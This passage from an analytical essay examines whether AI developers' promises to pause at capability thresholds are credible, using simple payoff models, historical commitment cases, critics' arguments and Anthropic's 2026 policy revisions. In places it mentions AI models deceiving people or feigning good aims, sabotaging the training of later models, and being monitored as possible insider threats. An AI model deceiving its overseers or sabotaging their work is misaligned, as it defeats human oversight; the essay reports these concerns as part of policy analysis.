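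The case also supports part of Seip's remark. North and Weingast wrote that the Crown's opponents forced the new institutions on it, "often violently", and that the Crown nearly won. William accepted limits that his predecessors had fought, and gained an army as a result. This is good evidence that limits can widen a ruler's options, but much weaker evidence that rulers will accept them voluntarily.

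### A small model of a promise to pause

A simple arithmetic model shows the logic these cases share. Suppose a developer promises a conditional pause. Outsiders who believe the promise grant the developer latitude, such as contracts, capital or permission to operate, worth *B* in total. The trigger occurs with probability *p*, and a pause costs the developer *D*. If the developer breaks its promise instead, it incurs a breaking cost *C*, such as fines, lost customers or staff resignations. The model includes only the developer's own gains and losses, not any harm its AI might do to others.

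The developer loses *pD* on average by keeping the promise, so it gains from binding itself if *B* is greater than *pD*. But when the trigger comes, it already has the latitude, and it pauses only if *C*, the loss from breaking the promise, is at least *D*, the loss from pausing. Outsiders can work this out too, so they believe the promise only if *C* is at least *D*.

Let *p* = 0.2, and let *B* = 10 and *D* = 30 in any unit of money. The promise then costs 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average, less than the 10 it could bring in, so the developer would like to make it.

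If the developer would lose 40 by breaking its promise, it would rather pause and lose 30. Outsiders therefore believe the promise and grant the latitude, and the developer gains 10 − 6 = 4 on average. Four times in five the trigger never comes and the developer ends up 10 ahead, but one time in five it has to pause and ends up 20 behind, worse off than if it had never promised.

If the penalty for breaking its promise is only 5, the developer would break the promise when the trigger came. Outsiders foresee this and grant nothing. If the developer promises anyway, it loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, so it does better to stay silent. The lighter penalty therefore rules out a bargain that would have earned it 4. The developer would choose a penalty of 40 instead, because it would then keep its promise and never incur the penalty.

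All this assumes that outsiders know a developer's breaking cost. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treat credibility as a matter of degree, measured by the known chance that a central bank will abandon its plan. A developer's credibility can also be partial. Suppose outsiders can't tell a developer with a breaking cost of 40, which would pause, from one with a breaking cost of 5, which would not, and they grant latitude in proportion to their confidence that they are dealing with the first. If they are 50 percent confident, they grant 5. The first developer then loses by promising, since 5 − 6 = −1, while the second gains 5 − 1 = 4.

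The sincere developer's promise is profitable only if outsiders are more than 60 percent confident in it, while the insincere developer needs only 10 percent. When confidence is between those figures, only insincere developers have a financial reason to promise, so outsiders who understand this should trust a promise even less. A sincere developer therefore has a strong reason to show what it would lose by breaking its promise.

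The value of the promise also depends on when the reward comes. If lenders took decades to trust the reformed English state, outsiders may also want to see a developer pause before they reward it. The developer would then gain the 10 only if the trigger came and it lost 30 by pausing, so the promise would be worth 0.2 × (10 − 30) = −4 on average.

### An exit with a price

An unbreakable promise can turn out badly, as it did for Darius. Economists faced this problem when looking for ways to make a promise of low inflation believable. One method is to put monetary policy in the hands of a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Inflation then stays low, but such a banker will do too little to help in a severe recession.

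*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) proposed that the government keep the power to dismiss the central banker, but suffer a loss if it uses that power. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the loss, so the banker can ignore political pressure and people trust the promise of low inflation. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the loss, and the banker, knowing this, gives way. New Zealand has had a roughly similar arrangement, which lets the government override its central bank in an economic crisis.

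The size of the cost determines how much credibility the government gives up and how much flexibility it gains. To see this in the pause model, suppose that a pause costs 30, as before, nine times in ten, but costs 100 one time in ten, perhaps because it would bankrupt the company. Outsiders reduce the developer's latitude in proportion to how often they expect it to break its promise when a pause is triggered.

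| Cost of breaking the promise | If a pause costs 30 | If a pause costs 100 | Latitude granted | Average gain from promising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Breaks | Breaks | 0 | −4.0 |
| 40 | Pauses | Breaks | 9 | 2.8 |
| 90 | Pauses | Breaks | 9 | 1.8 |
| Breaking is impossible | Pauses | Pauses | 10 | 2.6 |

If breaking its promise to pause carries a penalty of 40, the developer pauses in ordinary cases and accepts the penalty in the extreme one. It does slightly better than it would with an unbreakable promise. A penalty of 20 is too low, because the developer would always accept it, and 90 is so high that being able to break the promise doesn't make up for the freedom the developer loses. With these figures, any penalty between 30 and 50 is better for the developer than an unbreakable promise.

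If an escape clause can be used without penalty, its effectiveness depends entirely on how clear its conditions are and who decides whether they are met. Schelling warned that any visible loophole weakens a commitment, because the other side will expect the committed party to use it.

An exit is also harder to justify for an AI developer than for a central bank. In a deep recession the public wants the central bank to make an exception, so the people who relied on its promise benefit. But a pause that would bankrupt a developer may be just as important to everyone else as a cheap one. Outsiders might then withdraw more than a tenth of the latitude. If they granted less than 8.8 instead of 9, the developer would do better with the unbreakable promise.

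Developers may still prefer a weak promise. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) found in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that a government that commits more firmly to a fixed exchange rate loses more if it abandons the rate, and that this potential loss is a key reason why governments avoid firm commitments. A developer that is unsure how much it would lose by pausing has the same reason for caution.

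### What a threshold promise needs

For outsiders to believe a developer's promise to pause, the promise needs a trigger they can see, a penalty for breaking it, limits on rewriting it, and someone who gives the developer something in return.

The trigger has to be visible because a developer is penalized only if somebody notices the breach. If outsiders would notice a proportion *v* of breaches, the expected penalty falls from *C* to *vC*. With a penalty of 40 and a loss of 30 from pausing, outsiders have to notice at least three breaches in four for the commitment to hold. This is difficult with capability evaluations, since the developer usually runs them itself on a model that nobody outside has used. Vague wording also lets a developer deny a breach. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for deviations to be obvious. Schelling advised tying commitments to visible acts, even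 ones that don't matter in themselves, as when a law punishes people for carrying weapons because their use is harder to prevent. Anthropic's 2023 promise to test its models at set increases in effective compute followed this pattern, although outsiders still relied on the company to report how much compute it had used.

Schelling also doubted that it was wise to rely entirely on one critical point. People may not believe that someone will carry out a single drastic response, but they can watch a series of small ones. A developer that delayed a release by a few weeks at each early warning sign would give outsiders some evidence of what it would do at the threshold, while giving up little.

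The longer the pause, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose the developer loses 5 for each month it pauses, so that the pause that loses it 30 lasts six months. A penalty of 5 is then enough to make it wait one month, and 40 is enough for eight. This helps reconcile the model with Karnofsky's view that embarrassment could drive companies to prepare their safeguards. Embarrassment may be enough when the safeguards are nearly ready, but it is unlikely to hold a company to the pause of several years that he feared in 2026, when the company would lose 60 a year at the same rate.

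Limits on rewriting a promise matter because an amendment can be an easy way out. If a developer would lose 40 by breaking the promise but only 5 by changing it, it will change it, and outsiders will treat the promise as if the penalty were 5. North and Weingast made the same point about kings: a rule that the ruler can easily revise has very different effects from an identical rule that he can't. Anthropic did rewrite its promise in February 2026. A company could give an outside body a veto over changes, as Parliament had over the Crown's loans, though Schelling's house seller shows that the body must have no reason to sell its consent. The company could also delay the effect of any change. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new economic rules take effect, with quick changes allowed only in emergencies. Even six months' notice would mean that a developer facing a six-month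 pause gained little from a last-minute amendment, because the pause would be over by the time the new rule applied.

The last condition is that someone gives the developer something in return for its promise. Without that, *B* is zero and the promise in the example leaves the developer 6 worse off on average. It may still make the promise to guard against its own later temptations, as Ulysses did, but it can't expect to profit. The English settlement lasted partly because the Crown got so much from it. Parliament provided regular taxes in exchange for a say over policy, and those taxes paid for William's war and removed much of the Crown's need to cheat lenders.

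Paying the reward in instalments also helps. A developer that receives the whole 10 at once risks only the penalty if it breaks its promise. If it expects 10 a year for the next four years, it also stands to lose 40 in income, which is more than the cost of the pause. This threat is weaker if the developer thinks the next two years will decide its future, because it then has only 20 to lose. It is also weaker if the developer finds a new investor who doesn't care about the promise, as Edward I did with the Italian bankers.

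Lenders to the English Crown had Parliament to bargain for them as a group. The people who would benefit from an AI developer's pause have no such body unless a government acts for them. Each customer is safer if the developer pauses, whether or not that customer helped pay for the pause, so each has a reason to let others pay.

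## The case that the frameworks serve the developers who write them

AI developers write their own promises to pause, because no parliament bargains with them on behalf of the people their models might harm. Critics have argued since the autumn of 2023 that these promises mainly suit the companies. Many of these critics don't accuse anyone of lying, but think sincere and cynical companies would find much the same terms convenient.

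### Scaling as the default

Under a conditional pause, development stops only after someone finds evidence of danger, and the company never has to show that continuing is safe. Critics think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, especially if scaling itself creates the risk of extinction, as *Taking control* (2023) argues.

Siméon Campos, who was then working on European and international AI standards, made the argument at length in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), written under the name simeon_c. He compared the frameworks with how other dangerous industries handle risk. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then has to show that its actual risk is lower. If it can't determine its actual risk, it has failed. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to keep the theoretical chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per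 year, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million. Engineers can defend these figures because they know how a reactor works and how it can fail. Nobody understood large language models that well, so Campos thought uncertainty should count against continuing.

The choice of default matters most when tests can reveal danger but can't rule it out. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a developer's tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous ones and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 models, eight fail and two of the 92 that pass are dangerous, so a model that passes still has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. A developer that stops only when a model fails a test will go ahead with it, but a developer that has to show the risk is below 1 percent can't go ahead until its tests catch at least 91 percent of dangerous models.

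One defender of Anthropic's policy in the 2023 forum debates agreed that the burden of proof probably belonged on those who wanted to scale. But the same person worried that researchers might have to build stronger models to gather evidence of safety, and that such a rule would forbid building them without that evidence. The evidence would also have to be very strong. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* considers what it would take to reduce existential risk to 0.25 percent. Even on very optimistic assumptions, a developer would need evidence 13 times as likely to turn up if its system were safe as if it were not.

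A strict burden of proof could mean a halt of unknown length. Some critics would welcome that, but others doubt companies would be held to the burden in practice. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines a rule that requires a company to persuade outside auditors that a model is safe, and to halt development until it has answered their concerns. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and Westover expects companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

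People who disagree about the default often disagree about how dangerous the next model will be. One participant in the 2023 debates would have been very surprised if the next generation carried a substantial risk of extinction. Another, who supported the open letter's six-month pause, had the same hunch but didn't trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and the people exposed to it had no idea that anyone was taking this risk with their lives. Later models haven't caused such a catastrophe, but both participants would have expected that, so it does little to settle the argument.

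In 2026 Anthropic moved partway towards the critics' position. Its revised policy recommends that developers whose models pass certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it if other developers don't.

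### The developer as author and judge

A developer with a safety framework usually chooses the threshold, designs the test, picks the safeguard and decides whether it is good enough. Its staff can make each choice in good faith and still lean towards continuing development every time.

Vague wording in a framework can serve the developer that wrote it. In its first policy, Anthropic described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a figure below one in a thousand, and considered one in a hundred alarming. If the unlikely event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

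A sample threshold from METR described a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon as well as a specialist with a doctorate could. Campos similarly asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only a tenth of them, and he saw no way to answer without a stated level of acceptable risk.

Campos was also troubled that Anthropic had already decided which safeguards would be enough for ASL-3 models while it was still working out how much biological risk those models posed. He wondered whether any result could make the company stop for two years and throw out its ASL-3 rules.

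A developer can also move its thresholds as models improve. One later forum post suggested that companies should act as though they had written their if-then commitments in 2020. A commitment from that year might have called for a pause once AI systems seemed to deceive people or pretend to have the right aims, and the writer thought models had since done so or come very close. Findings that people considered alarming in 2020 had become ordinary for models already on sale.

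Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, came to a similar view of Anthropic's 2026 policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he expects the policy to have some influence on what the company does, but concludes that "the central principle is trust" because the company can change the contents at any time. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework and had reached version 3.4 by July.

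Supporters never meant this arrangement to last. One defender accepted that Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 later was an IOU, and wrote that ideally an independent body would have drawn up a standard by the time it fell due, which Anthropic could just sign on to.

Putting a number on the risk wouldn't remove the need for judgement either. When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, their estimates were above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. But a company could easily find experts who would give a lower figure. He therefore proposed that an independent body choose a panel with a representative range of views and no conflicts of interest. The panel would estimate, for example, how likely Russia or China was to steal an ASL-3 model in a given year, and would publish its methods. Its members would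 probably disagree widely, but the company couldn't pick the answer it liked.

By November 2026, after three years of companies judging themselves, one of the main defenders of the frameworks agreed with some of their sharpest critics that outsiders should make the final decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would require independent testing and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also wanted governments to be able to block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects such decisions to be contentious and the power to block models to cause many huge problems, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public.

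### Safeguards that money can buy

In the autumn of 2023, forum users argued about whether Anthropic had really promised a pause. If its ASL-3 tests gave warning, the company mainly had to improve its security before scaling further. Critics saw these measures as a checklist that would be expensive, but that Anthropic knew how to complete and could start at any time, regardless of what its models could do. One critic couldn't picture a situation in which the company wanted to keep scaling but couldn't. The same critic compared the commitment to OpenAI's promise to devote a substantial share of its computing power to alignment research, the effort to give AI systems the aims their makers intend. That promise was also expensive, the critic argued, but calling it a conditional pause would have been misleading.

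The conditions for the next level were looser still. Another critic observed that a blog post would be enough to fulfill Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4, and wanted conditions the company might fail to meet. For instance, Anthropic could promise that no government could steal the model without spending a stated sum, and let an independent team of attackers test the claim.

Defenders answered that a conditional pause is supposed to work this way, as a deadline that a company can meet by starting early. One defender conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause, but saw a reasonable chance that the security requirements alone would cause one. Traders in a prediction market on the question at one point gave Anthropic a 35 percent chance of pausing for at least a month. That persuaded one critic that the promise might be firmer than it had looked.

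Both sides described the rule correctly. A checklist can force a company to wait, but only until the slowest item is done, and a rich company can speed up many of the items. The charge that the frameworks serve developers is more serious when it concerns safeguards that no company can buy quickly. Campos noticed one such gap in 2023. He thought Russia or China would have a significant chance of obtaining a model close to catastrophically dangerous, because ASL-3 security would make theft expensive for governments but not prevent it. A promise to prevent such theft altogether would have been much harder to keep.

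If critics are right about the checklist, a company will complete the items it can manage and rewrite its promise when it reaches the others. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 fits this prediction, but it also fits Karnofsky's explanation that security against states would have required stopping for years. The two accounts differ on whether the company would have kept a promise that required it to stop for only six months.

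### Credit now, costs later

Critics think a company would publish a promise to pause whether or not it meant to keep it, because the promise can bring benefits immediately and the company may never have to pause. The benefits include goodwill from customers and officials, and help in recruiting engineers who want to work somewhere that cares about safety.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei says that Anthropic's interpretability research, part of its safety work, often attracted recruits. He encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then built their own interpretability teams. Anthropic lost an advantage over its rivals, but he thought the wider field was better off.

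Supporters take this as evidence of the race to the top, since rivals copied the safety work to compete for people. Critics see talented engineers joining a company that builds ever stronger models. One complained that respected figures had urged engineers to apply and wealthy allies had invested, but Anthropic then turned to commercial products for Amazon and work for the military. Amodei's story fits both readings. It also concerns a research programme that people could inspect in published papers, whereas a recruit attracted by a promise to pause has to trust the company to keep it.

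By 2026 some critics saw the warnings themselves as salesmanship. That September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its most capable models more slowly, and the heads of several rival companies quickly agreed. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) described existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department, and slowing the frontier as a moat that keeps competitors out. The second claim needs more support than the first. A limit on the most capable models would hold back the leading companies and give others time to catch up, so it would protect the leaders only if the accompanying rules were harder for smaller companies to follow.

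*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an October 2026 exchange that directly addressed the question of cost. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its professed caution. They included making deals for $500 billion of computing power, spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and abandoning its unilateral promise to stop. Amodei replied with a list of things the company had done in the past year at a high commercial cost. It had backed California's AI safety law when that was politically risky, put strict biological filters on its models, delayed its Mythos model and declined to sell to Chinese companies. He defended the large computing deals as ordinary business, and said a company has far more influence on the industry when it is at the frontier.

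Amodei accepted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for everything on his list. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had been costly, but thought that other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. The list is better evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety than that it would pause at a threshold, because most of the decisions let the company keep training stronger models and a long pause would not.

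In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 but held back for fear of starting a race, which he said had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic had no published framework at the time, so it can't have been protecting the reputation of one. The episode therefore shows restraint by its leaders, but not that a written promise produced it.

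### Support for an unconditional pause

Campos objected to the name "responsible scaling policy" because it implies that a company will keep scaling before anyone has run the safety tests. He wanted to call the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He added that if a system carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, "catastrophic scaling" would be a better description.

Other critics thought the idea was doing political damage. The campaign group Control AI formed in October 2023, shortly before governments met for the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* accuses the major companies of promoting policies that looked cautious but would let them build more powerful models "without limits or guardrails". The group takes credit for keeping an endorsement of scaling out of the summit's official statement,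 and reports that the British prime minister refused to use the term when asked.

"Without limits" is an exaggeration, since Anthropic's policy did set conditions for training and release. If Control AI was responsible, its success was short-lived, because sixteen companies agreed to much the same idea under a different name at the next summit, in Seoul six months later.

Some campaigners also criticized AI safety researchers. They argued that many researchers believed it would be best to stop, but thought a stop was infeasible and worried that officials would take them less seriously if they asked for one. The campaigners said these researchers misled the public by recommending something milder and keeping quiet about what they really wanted.

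Several prominent supporters of the frameworks had been open about this. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that it might be right to spend decades or more paused, or alternating between small steps forward and further pauses. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Hubinger opened his essay by calling the campaign for a pause "great", though he thought it lacked a clear policy.

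Policymakers could have got a different impression from the companies. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei described one extreme as building and releasing AI as fast as possible, and the other as stopping development, either indefinitely or for a set period. He had some sympathy for the second position but said it didn't make much sense to him, and he offered his company's policy as the alternative. A listener would have thought a conditional pause was the sensible middle course. Yet two of the people who had developed it considered a longer, enforced pause safer if the world could manage one.

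As a remedy, Campos asked companies to begin each framework by admitting that they had written it while racing one another, that they couldn't show it was sufficient, and that governments shouldn't adopt it as policy. He said they could also promise to accept stricter measures if all their large competitors did. Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but didn't think that was the real point of disagreement. He cared more about whether the policies would make better laws easier to pass later, and Campos doubted there would be time for that.

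Nobody has shown that the frameworks reduced support for an unconditional pause. The leading companies had ignored the March 2023 letter for six months before Anthropic published the first framework, so a halt was hardly imminent. The frameworks also didn't end the argument over a pause. In late 2026 Lifland was calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, while Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

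Westover suggests another way in which promising to pause later could make any pause less likely. Other companies and governments find it hard to believe a developer that says it will stop once AI becomes dangerous, whereas one that stops now, at its own expense, shows them it is serious. A pause that begins only when a test finds warning signs might also take people by surprise and leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thought.

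### Telling a self-serving framework from a sincere one that failed

Much of the record looks the same whichever side is right:

| What happened | How supporters read it | How critics read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work attracted recruits to Anthropic | Rivals had to improve their own safety work to compete | The company gained engineers who made its models stronger |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months | Anthropic set an example | A standard that companies write for themselves became normal |
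| A company finishes its safeguards in time and never pauses | The deadline made it start early | The company set itself an easy list |
| A company drops its promise to pause | It learned that one company couldn't do this alone | It kept the promise only while doing so was cheap |

A company's behavior helps show whether its framework is sincere or self-serving only if one kind of company is more likely to behave that way than the other. Suppose 60 percent of sincere companies would drop a promise to pause once it became very expensive, and 90 percent of self-serving ones would. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely, and then saw a company drop its promise, should lower their estimate of the chance that it was sincere only from 50 percent to 40 percent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9)), even though the news may feel like proof.

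Spending records from before a company reached the threshold would be better evidence of its motives. A company that meant to keep its promise would have estimated the cost of the hardest safeguards early and started on the slow ones even if customers couldn't see them. One interested mainly in its reputation would have spent on safeguards it could advertise or needed anyway to sell its products. If internal plans showed that nobody had estimated the cost of protection against states until the threshold was close, it would be hard to believe that the company had ever planned to meet that requirement.

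The timing of changes also matters. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of each recent version of its policy, so outsiders can see whether a threshold became looser. To know why, they would also need to know when staff first saw the relevant test results. A company that sincerely misjudged its thresholds in 2023 should find some too strict and others too lenient, and correct both. If it relaxed only the ones its next model was about to reach, critics would have a much stronger case.

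A company could also let a panel it didn't choose decide whether it had met its own conditions, as Campos proposed. A sincere company has more to gain from this than a self-serving one, because the panel's verdict could earn it trust that its own assurances can't. A company might reasonably refuse for fear of leaking dangerous information, so refusal wouldn't prove bad faith. But it could address that concern by sharing the panel's full findings only with a government.

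The most convincing evidence that a company had kept its word would be a pause it never advertised. A public delay costs money but earns praise, so a company that cared only about its image might choose one. One of Anthropic's defenders said in 2023 that the company might not announce an internal pause, in which case only auditors with access to its training records could find out that it had kept its word.

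## The case for public goals in place of a binding promise

Holden Karnofsky helped design conditional pauses in 2023. Starting in February 2025, he pressed Anthropic to stop promising them, and a year later he led the rewrite that removed the promise from its policy. He had come to think that a company reduces risk more by setting public goals it can reach and reporting candidly on the remaining danger than by binding itself to pause.

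### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the promise to pause when safeguards fall behind. Anthropic kept only a promise to delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors. It also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, because it now considered such lists "overly rigid".

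Some thresholds changed too. As GovAI explains, the old policy had a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model reached it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has a single, higher threshold for automated research and drops that requirement, though existing safeguards stayed in place.

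The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

| Ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
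| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than past ones | Extend the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and warn policymakers about likely threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state hackers |
| Sabotaging important work, such as the training of later models | Describe the models, the monitoring and the remaining risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models won't do this |
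| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Carry out a list of security, monitoring and testing projects | A strong argument covering top state attackers, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic expected to keep meeting its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but wouldn't guarantee it. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is widest for new weapons and automated research, where the recommended safeguards would have to stop governments.

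The projects appear in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and logs each change. It describes the goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It may revise them, but promises to try not to lower goals simply because it can't meet them.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must describe what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve each report. If the company's case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight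 body, must also approve it.

The third new element is outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete copy of the report and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. But version 3.0 requires a review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky defended this high bar by saying that nobody had much experience with such reviews and that the company would struggle to answer an unfair reviewer in public without revealing secrets.

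### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July. The changes, listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), don't all move the policy in the same direction.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where its remaining promises to delay didn't apply. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it is an easy promise to keep because it only requires the company to consider a pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

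Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons. Before, a model reached it by significantly helping a team to make a weapon that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to Covid-19, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists whose skills such a project would otherwise need. The first change makes the threshold easier to reach, and the second probably makes it harder.

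The automated-research threshold was the hardest to define. Version 3.0 put it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

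Version 3.4 also clarified that AI tools can double the pace of progress, compared with what it would be without them, and still not cross the threshold under the second test. Suppose progress would have halved because researchers were running out of easy ideas, but AI tools kept it at its old speed. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress hadn't accelerated. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. This reading also postpones the point at which outside review can become compulsory.

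The same version narrowed an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version was misleading. It now promises to show the complete report to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited copy to the rest.

### Why Karnofsky gave up on rigid promises

Karnofsky argues that a company writing a rule years in advance has to guess what danger will look like and which safeguards will help. The rule makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the guess is good, but it gets in the way of doing the right thing if the guess is bad.

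Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic's work on ASL-3 security. The standard emphasised the theft of model weights, so the company put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network. He thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that it had drawn attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

The 2023 rules also depended on danger being fairly easy to recognize. In practice, there have been long periods when Anthropic could not show through tests either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing alone during such a period would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He allowed that a pause might sometimes be right, but doubted that anyone could specify the circumstances in advance.

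This is a good argument against detailed rules, but it leaves out the reason a company would bind itself in advance, which is to guard against later temptation. Flexible rules let the company correct its earlier mistakes but weaken that protection. Karnofsky accepted that people who distrust AI companies are right to worry about temptation. Whether fixed or flexible rules are better depends on how far those people should trust the company's leaders to judge well when a great deal of money is at stake.

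He also objects to how the requirements were set. He and METR had asked what it would take to keep risk low without first asking whether a company could do it. In his view, making models resist jailbreaks about weapons turned out to be both ambitious and achievable. ASL-3 security meant different things to different employees. One version was achievable but undemanding, and another, which would have stopped even skilled insiders from stealing the weights, was out of reach. He says the requirements for the next level were nowhere near achievable.

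Karnofsky says that an unreachable requirement doesn't motivate anyone. As Anthropic prepared for ASL-4, he saw the urgency of earlier work disappear. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the deadline came late. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, which could have badly damaged the company with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were below those thresholds. He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

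An example with illustrative figures shows how this could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a company counts failing to identify a dangerous model as a loss of 50, and the extra safeguards that follow from declaring a model dangerous as a loss of 5. It should declare the model dangerous once it thinks the chance of danger is above 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent. If a declaration also triggers a long pause, bringing the total loss from declaring to 40, the company waits until the chance is above 80 percent. When the evidence is unclear, it may never declare the model dangerous.

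The arithmetic is stronger evidence for Karnofsky's diagnosis than for his remedy. The pressure exists because the company that would have to pause also judges whether a pause is required. Anthropic responded by dropping the binding promise to pause. It could instead have let someone else make the judgement, such as the independent panel that Siméon Campos proposed in 2023.

Karnofsky concludes that companies should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He argues that a burdensome rule that adds little safety will lead staff to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and may turn people against safety policies in general.

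### How much the RAND finding proves

Anthropic cited a study on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, to show that some safeguards were beyond any one company. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. According to the study, SL5 was "currently not possible" and reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

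That finding supports Karnofsky's claim that no company could promise to withstand every attacker, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had promised something impossible at the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the level below, SL4, from its own commitments. GovAI describes SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic still recommends roughly that level of security to the whole industry for new weapons and automated research.

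The case that SL4 was out of reach therefore depends on Karnofsky's judgement that Anthropic couldn't build protection against states in time without slowing down drastically. He may well be right, and he knew Anthropic's systems from the inside. But his judgement means the safeguard was incompatible with the company's planned pace, which is the situation a conditional pause is meant for.

### Whether a goal without a halt still forces work

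Karnofsky thinks the old policy drew most of its force from the leadership's public endorsement of a goal, rather than from the threat of a pause. Everyone at Anthropic knew about the endorsement, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. His best evidence is the work to prevent jailbreaks. The company had to build filters to screen what users asked and what models answered, fit them into its products, deal with complaints about wrongly blocked requests and persuade business partners to use them too. This needed help from many busy departments, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy.

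However, Anthropic did that work while its policy still contained the pause commitment. The episode shows that a public goal backed by a possible halt can move a large company, and can't show how much the halt contributed. The Roadmap is a better test because missing a goal carries no fixed penalty. Here are the main results by 19 October 2026, from the current Roadmap and Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old versions:

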